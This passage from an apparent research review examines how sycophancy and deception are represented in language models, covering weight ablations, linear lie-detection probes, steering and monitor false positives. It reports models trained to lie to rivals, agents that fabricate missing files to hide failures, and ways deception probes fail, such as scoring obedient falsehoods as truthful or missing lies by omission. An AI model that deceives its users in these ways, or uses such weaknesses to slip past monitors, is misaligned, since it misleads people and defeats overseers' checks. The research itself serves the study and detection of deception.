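| Right | Right | Right, as before |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong, so the correction fails |

Only the last row requires the model to use information from the user. The genuine agreement in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* belongs to the second row, at least in the main datasets, where the researchers had checked that the model knew the answers. A model that completely ignored the user would still show genuine agreement, so preserving it does not prove that the model can still learn from the user.

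Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) made the closest measurement, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, by editing individual weights. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would suppress sycophantic answers, and protected the weights most important for ordinary questions and instructions. They then set 1,000 of the remaining weights to zero, in a model with billions. On held-out questions, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the user fell from 57.4 to 37.5 percent. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same matrices left the rate at 57.4 percent, and neither edit changed general ability much.

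The test of corrections used questions the model had answered wrongly, with the user stating the right answer. The table shows how much the user's claim raised the log-odds of the claimed answer.

| Model | User's claim | Original shift | After the edit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | 5.91 | 2.95 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Incorrect | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 19.06 | 13.29 | 30% |
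| Qwen2.5-7B | Incorrect | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |

A shift of 5.91 multiplies the odds of the claimed answer by about 370, and one of 2.95 by about 19. In Llama, the edit weakened the response to correct claims even more than the response to false ones. The two rows use different questions, so the exact comparison is uncertain, but the edit clearly weakened the response to useful corrections too.

The edit by Shapira and colleagues also weakened the effect of claims attributed to experts, textbooks and tools. When they selected weights again using only such sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original selection, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they repeated the original selection with new samples. Part of the mechanism therefore seems to handle asserted answers from any source. The edit did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback on users' work, which is consistent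 with praise and agreement being separate.

Tests on larger models support the same conclusion. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed false claims from apparently credible sources more often than false claims from the user. They followed the user's false claims about equally often whether they were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer. This is evidence that the models did not agree mainly to please the user. However, they gave an unsupported claim somewhat more weight when it came from the user than from an unnamed third party.

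These experiments don't show what ablating Chen and colleagues' opinion heads would do, because the 1,000 weights may not affect those heads. In Llama, one result matches their findings. The edit reduced the effect of a wrong answer proposed by the user by 35 percent but the effect of mere doubt by only 11 percent, as we would expect if the two effects had separate mechanisms. In Qwen, the two reductions were similar to each other, at 42 and 39 percent.

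### Pressure and evidence

A model has better reason to change its answer when the user supports a correction with evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares giving in to unsupported pressure with accepting a factual note. For each behavior, it computes a difference-in-means direction from activations with and without the user's follow-up message. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The 50 most important MLP neurons for each behavior also overlapped by 38 to 90 percent.

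They interpret this as a shared mechanism, but any follow-up message would contribute to both differences, because the model has to read another turn and answer again whether the message contains pressure or evidence. Subtracting activations after a neutral message, such as a request to repeat the answer, would remove that common part.

Their training experiments are more direct. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, it gave in 32.9 points less often. It also corrected itself after seeing evidence 53.7 points less often, or 48.9 points less often when the user presented the evidence as a personal claim. But on a dataset of questions about people and places, the same kind of training lowered the rate of giving in by 41.9 points and raised the rate of correction by about 10. Training a model to resist pressure therefore often makes it less likely to correct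 itself, but not always.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how models respond to user corrections that come without evidence. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 percent of correct suggestions. A method that trained the models' reasoning raised this to 64.8 to 79.6 percent, and the models still resisted false suggestions. Training can evidently make a model more selective about which suggestions it accepts, which removing the user's opinion could not do.

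### Reconciling the two accounts

The results on opinion heads suggest that one signal carries the user's answer whether or not it is correct, while the steering results suggest that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate. Both can be true because the measurements come from different stages. At the last token of the prompt, the activations contain a pointer to what the user believes. By the end of the reply, the model has produced an answer, and its activations can reflect whether that answer conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. The same opinion signal can therefore lead to two kinds of agreement with different activations at the end of the reply.

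Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could compare the two interventions directly. They could use questions where the model is wrong and the user is right, ablating the opinion heads in one run and subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction in another. If the opinion account is right, the ablation should keep the model from accepting the user's correction.

Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction might also stop a mistaken model from accepting a correct answer. If the direction encodes agreement with claims the model represents as false, it should be active in this case too, because the mistaken model represents the correct answer as false. An unsupported correction and an unsupported mistake both contradict what the model would have said, and its activations may not indicate which is true. To resist mistakes and still accept corrections, a model would have to weigh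 the evidence behind the user's claim, and neither intervention helps it do that.

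## Deception: lying, falsehood and being told to lie

A sycophantic model says something false because the user believes it. In studies of deception, the falsehood usually comes from an order to lie, a role or an incentive, so a direction that separates lies from honest answers could encode the falsehood of the statement, the model's knowledge that it is false, the order to lie, the role, or an intent to mislead. In a typical instructed lie, most of these occur together. In other cases they come apart:

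| Case | False statement | Model knows the truth | Prompt asks for a falsehood | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie on instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Uninstructed lie for gain | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Mistake | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sarcasm on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Playing a flat-earther | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Truth despite an order to lie | No | Yes | Yes | No |

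Intent is the hardest to establish. A model told to lie may represent the goal of misleading someone, or it may only be following the prompt. Believing that the scenario is a test could also affect its answer.

### Probes built from pairs of instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the probes that most later studies test, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

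1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Insert it as the model's reply after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and again after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five, so that the example ends at "The blue whale is the".
4. Train a classifier to tell which instruction the model received.

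Both copies contain the same words, so the probe can't learn whether the statement is true. The probes still transferred well to strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading, with scores of 0.96 to 0.999. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues inserted true facts, so the training examples contained no lies. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that they acknowledged both this and evidence that their probe partly detects whether a scenario is related to deception.

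### When two labels agree

Jayabahu's main argument is that if two labels agree on all of a probe's training data, that data can't show which label the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flipped to a rival. The true bit and the expected answer are the same with an ally but opposite with a rival, so a probe that reads the expected answer will rank the rival conversations backward.

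Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this game until it lied to every rival. The model's activations still encoded the truth in those conversations, because a truth probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on them. A probe trained only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on the same activations.

This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have just detected a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. Copying is a less likely explanation in a harder version of the task, where a Gemma model instructed to lie had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24.

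The same problem affects probes built from pairs of instructions when the model writes its own answers. Let d_honest be the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction, and d_deceptive the share under the deceptive one. The labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree whenever the model obeys, so with equally many trials under each instruction,

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

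Suppose the model lies 2 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 98 percent under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of trials under each, the labels for instruction and lying agree at a rate of ½(0.98 + 0.98) = 0.98. In 1,000 trials, they differ only on ten lies told under the honest instruction and ten truths told under the deceptive one. A probe that detected only the instruction would therefore classify 98 percent of the answers correctly. As with Frank's perfect probes on shuffled labels, high accuracy would be weak evidence of what the probe had detected.

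The calculation needs only the model's behavior, so researchers can do it before they train a probe. Jayabahu measured these rates:

| Model and instruction | Lies when told to be honest | Lies when told to deceive | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, direct order | 0% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct order | 11.8% | 68.8% | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hint | 0% | 55.3% | 0.776 |
| Gemma-2-9B, hint | 0% | 3.8% | 0.519 |

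A good test needs enough lies to detect, as well as low agreement between the labels. In the last row, the labels often differ only because the model hardly ever lied.

When the researcher inserts the same statement under an instruction to be honest and an instruction to lie, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did, the instruction doesn't predict whether the statement is false. But it coincides perfectly with any intent to deceive that it produces, so the training data can't separate an order to lie from an intention to carry it out.

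### Breaking the tie

Only trials in which the model disobeys can separate the labels. Jayabahu took trials in which the model was ordered to lie and tested whether an instruction probe gave higher scores to the lies than to the truthful answers. The test required at least 25 answers of each kind, which would take about 25 / 0.02 = 1,250 trials if the model obeyed 98 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-14B lied in all 1,490 of its trials, so it could not be tested.

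In Gemma-2-9B, Jayabahu trained five probes, each on four wordings of the instructions, and tested them on the fifth. Two of the test wordings produced enough disobedience:

| Test at the final layer | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Does the prompt order a lie? | 0.942 | 0.867 |
| Given the order, did the model lie? | 0.607 | 0.080 |

Both probes detected the order to lie in a wording they had not seen. One weakly tracked lying, while the other ranked nearly all lies below the truthful answers. The two probes differed in both training and test wordings, so comparing them doesn't explain why the second probe's ranking was reversed. The results do show that a probe can reliably detect an order to lie without detecting lies.

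von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, crossed truth with role-play. They gave three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and kept questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. They count any statement that contradicts the assistant's usual answer as a lie, even if it fits the persona.

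The true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the personas, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the system prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In another test, the true answer broke the user's instruction and the false one followed it. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate replies are a correct 13 in round brackets and an incorrect 11 in square ones. The table shows how well probes ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

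| Training data for the probe | Different system prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

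The first two rows are versions of the probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The instruction-pair probe fell below chance once the system prompt no longer revealed the answer. But under a persona prompt, the true answer is also less likely and less obedient than the false one, so the drop doesn't show which variable the probe tracked. The brackets test is more specific, and in it almost every earlier probe scored the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth.

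### Falsehoods that deceive nobody

A monitor also has to ignore harmless falsehoods. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran the two Goldowsky-Dill probes on replies from Llama-3.3-70B that were not meant to fool the user. Every alarm was therefore a false positive:

| Task | Instruction-pair probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, or an actor's recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
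| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, or translating one | Below 36% | Below 36% |

The recital, paraphrase and translation tasks all used deceptive lines from the same dataset, such as a student's excuse to a teacher that a grandmother had surgery. The probes usually flagged the model when it recited such a line as the lying character, but usually not when it paraphrased or translated one. A lie in the text therefore can't be the whole explanation. The probes may respond to the model speaking as a liar, but the recital prompt also described the excuse as fabricated, and that description alone could have triggered them.

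Some of the alien's replies may not have been false, which makes its low rate less reassuring. In the example that Gupta and colleagues give, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

The two sets of tests also set different standards for a probe. Gupta and colleagues count it as an error when a probe flags a sarcastic falsehood, while von Klinski and colleagues penalize a probe for missing a flat-earther persona's falsehood, because the user sees the same false content whatever produced it. A perfect detector of false statements would pass the persona test and fail the sarcasm test, while a perfect detector of intent to deceive might do the opposite. A single score for "deception detection" doesn't show which standard was used.

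### Instructions and kinds of intent

Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B to find out which design choices matter. The honest and deceptive system prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variance in the probes' scores. The layer explained 2.7 percent, the training facts 2.5 percent and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent. In Llama-3.3-70B, the system prompts explained 71.0 percent.

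Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture intent rather than the content of a statement, and that different kinds of deception involve different kinds of intent. Their best example comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as true. On one part of MASK, a probe with the default instructions scored 0.374, worse than chance, while a probe whose instructions described dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

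Across ten datasets, the default probe averaged 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe aimed at a specific kind of deception for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same test data. They also report that on synthetic data, when the type of deception was known in advance, probes matched to that type often did better than the default.

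The 70.6 percent is weaker evidence for intent than it seems. The two classes of training examples differ only in their instructions, so the facts largely cancel out. Changing the instructions changes what the probe has to learn, so the instructions would dominate regardless of whether the probe encoded an intention, a role or the order itself. The match between the pressure instructions and the pressure benchmark is more informative, but it could also come from a shared representation of being under pressure, and honest speakers can be under pressure too.

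### Lies with and without an order

Steering experiments can test whether instructed and uninstructed lies share a cause. Luikham compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B, using scenarios in which the system prompt stated a fact and the user asked about it. For instructed deception, the prompt instructed the model to be honest, fabricate something or leave something out. For spontaneous deception, the prompt included only an incentive to deceive, and a language model judged the replies.

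At the reply tokens, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the chance level of 0.011. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed replies with 98 percent accuracy, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89 percent on spontaneous replies. When probes trained on instructed deception also had to classify its type, they recognized only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications.

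Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that detects them also detects the obvious ones. The judge's labels were also noisier than labels from the instructions, which may have kept the probes trained on spontaneous deception from relying on quirks of one setting.

Steering transferred in both directions too. The table gives the judge's average deception scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts that contained no order to deceive:

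| Edit | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Instructed direction added | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Spontaneous direction added | 45.9 | 87.8 |
| Instructed direction subtracted | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Spontaneous direction subtracted | 3.6 | 14.0 |

Fabrication was rare before steering, so Luikham separately examined the scenarios in which the model had fabricated. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.55 percent of these replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86.2 percent honest. These percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, too few to rank the two directions. Both clearly did better than random directions of equal size, but even those made an average of 35 percent of the replies honest.

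The suppression results don't rule out that the instructed direction encodes only what the model was told to do, even though these prompts contained no order to lie. The direction runs from an order to be honest to an order to deceive, so subtracting it could work like adding an order to be honest. A direction computed from prompts with an order to lie and prompts with no order would avoid this problem.

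The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. But at that token, a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception was right only 53 percent of the time. The instructed and spontaneous directions were also almost orthogonal there, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.01. So a direction can cause or prevent lies at a point where probes can't predict them.

### Agents before they lie

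In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied deception that nobody had requested. They gave agents built on Qwen3-14B tasks that lacked something essential, such as a working tool or the right file. An agent could report the problem or hide it, for example by fabricating the missing file. The researchers identified the first step that revealed the agent's choice and trained a detector on the average activations from the steps before that one.

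On the test runs, half of them deceptive, the detector scored 0.894. A detector scored 0.904 with the last seven of the earlier steps left out. Only runs with at least eight earlier steps can be used this way, so the two figures may cover different runs. When the researchers instead counted from the start of each run, the average score rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.80 after ten. This suggests that the signal develops as the agent works and isn't just a property of the task description.

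They then steered runs that the detector flagged, by adding the difference between honest and deceptive runs at every layer:

| Outcome without steering | Flagged runs | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Over the whole test set, deceptive outcomes fell from 50 to 27 percent. However, 13 honest runs became deceptive under an edit meant to increase honesty, and Li and colleagues report no random-direction control. Some of the 121 improvements may therefore have come from disturbing the run, regardless of direction, as about a third did in Luikham's control.

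The tasks also don't distinguish honesty from reporting failure. Every task lacked something the agent needed, so an honest outcome always meant admitting a failure. A direction for stopping and reporting failure would predict and change these outcomes just as well as a direction for honesty. Researchers could separate the two by giving a steered agent the tools it needs and checking whether it still reports that it failed.

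The agent's knowledge is another uncontrolled variable. An agent that had not noticed the tool was broken might report success by mistake, and its report would be labeled as deception. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels describe behavior and not intent.

### Detection without control

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the parts of an activation that a truth probe uses are also the parts that determine the answer. They told Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements incorrectly and split the probe's direction into sparse features. They ranked the features twice, once by similarity to the probe and once by how strongly they affected the choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both lists.

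Ablating features on both lists changed up to 27 percent of the answers. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 percent, but shifted the probe's reading about five times as much. Ablating random features changed 1 percent, though many of them may have been inactive. On statements not used in the ranking, the figures were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 percent, so the gap between the first two groups is probably modest.

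The features that Tiwari and colleagues removed had made the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that was correct. In a sample of 800 statements, the edits changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way. They did not make the model honest, since accuracy, which was 40 percent when the model was told to lie, did not improve.

Jayabahu's steering results have the same limitation. In a Gemma model told to lie to rivals, a probe trained on both allies and rivals detected the truth much better than one trained on allies alone, but steering along its direction changed the answer less. When the true bit was 1, steering at layer 32 produced truthful answers 37 to 52 percent of the time with the better probe's direction, and 16 to 93 percent of the time with the allies-only probe's. When the true bit was 0, steering with the better probe's direction never produced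 a truthful answer. A direction that controlled honesty would have increased truthful answers in both cases.

### Deception compared with refusal

Gupta and colleagues cite the refusal experiment by Arditi and colleagues as an example of strong causal evidence because it combined a targeted edit with checks on the model's other abilities. Luikham's steering study, which used random controls, comes fairly close to that standard. Deception research is further behind refusal research in separating the variables. Researchers have tested edits to refusal against separate judgments of harm, but they have so far used crossed conditions in deception research mostly to test probes. The steering experiments by Luikham and by Li and colleagues did not vary falsehood, orders and intent independently.

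A refusal is visible in the reply, but identifying a lie also requires knowing what the model knows. A researcher can ask a model how harmful a request is, but a model told to lie may also lie about whether it lied. Obedient models also make it hard to separate the order to lie from the act of lying, because they rarely lie without being told to or tell the truth when told to lie.

A closer equivalent of the refusal experiments would use the same false sentence in two conversations, as a joke in one and as a lie in the other. The researcher would swap the two conversations' activations along a candidate direction, then have the user ask a sincere follow-up question. If the direction encodes intent to mislead, the swap should make the model defend the falsehood in the joke conversation and abandon it in the lie conversation.

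The strongest evidence for the probes comes from the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. They trained it on true and false statements, negated statements, and questions for which the system prompt ordered the wrong answer. They labeled every answer by whether it was correct, so a probe that tracked only obedience would not fit the labels. Its perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, because its training data already included answers that were obedient but false. However, it was not trained on the personas, and it still scored at least 0.900 on them in all three models, whichever system prompt came first.

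Together with Jayabahu's probes trained on both allies and rivals, this is good evidence that a model's activations still differ between true and false answers when it is playing a role or following an order to lie. That could be enough for a monitor that flags false content, even if the probe doesn't detect what causes the lie. Such a monitor would probably also flag sarcasm, and it could miss replies that mislead by omission, the kind of deception Luikham's model showed most readily without an order.
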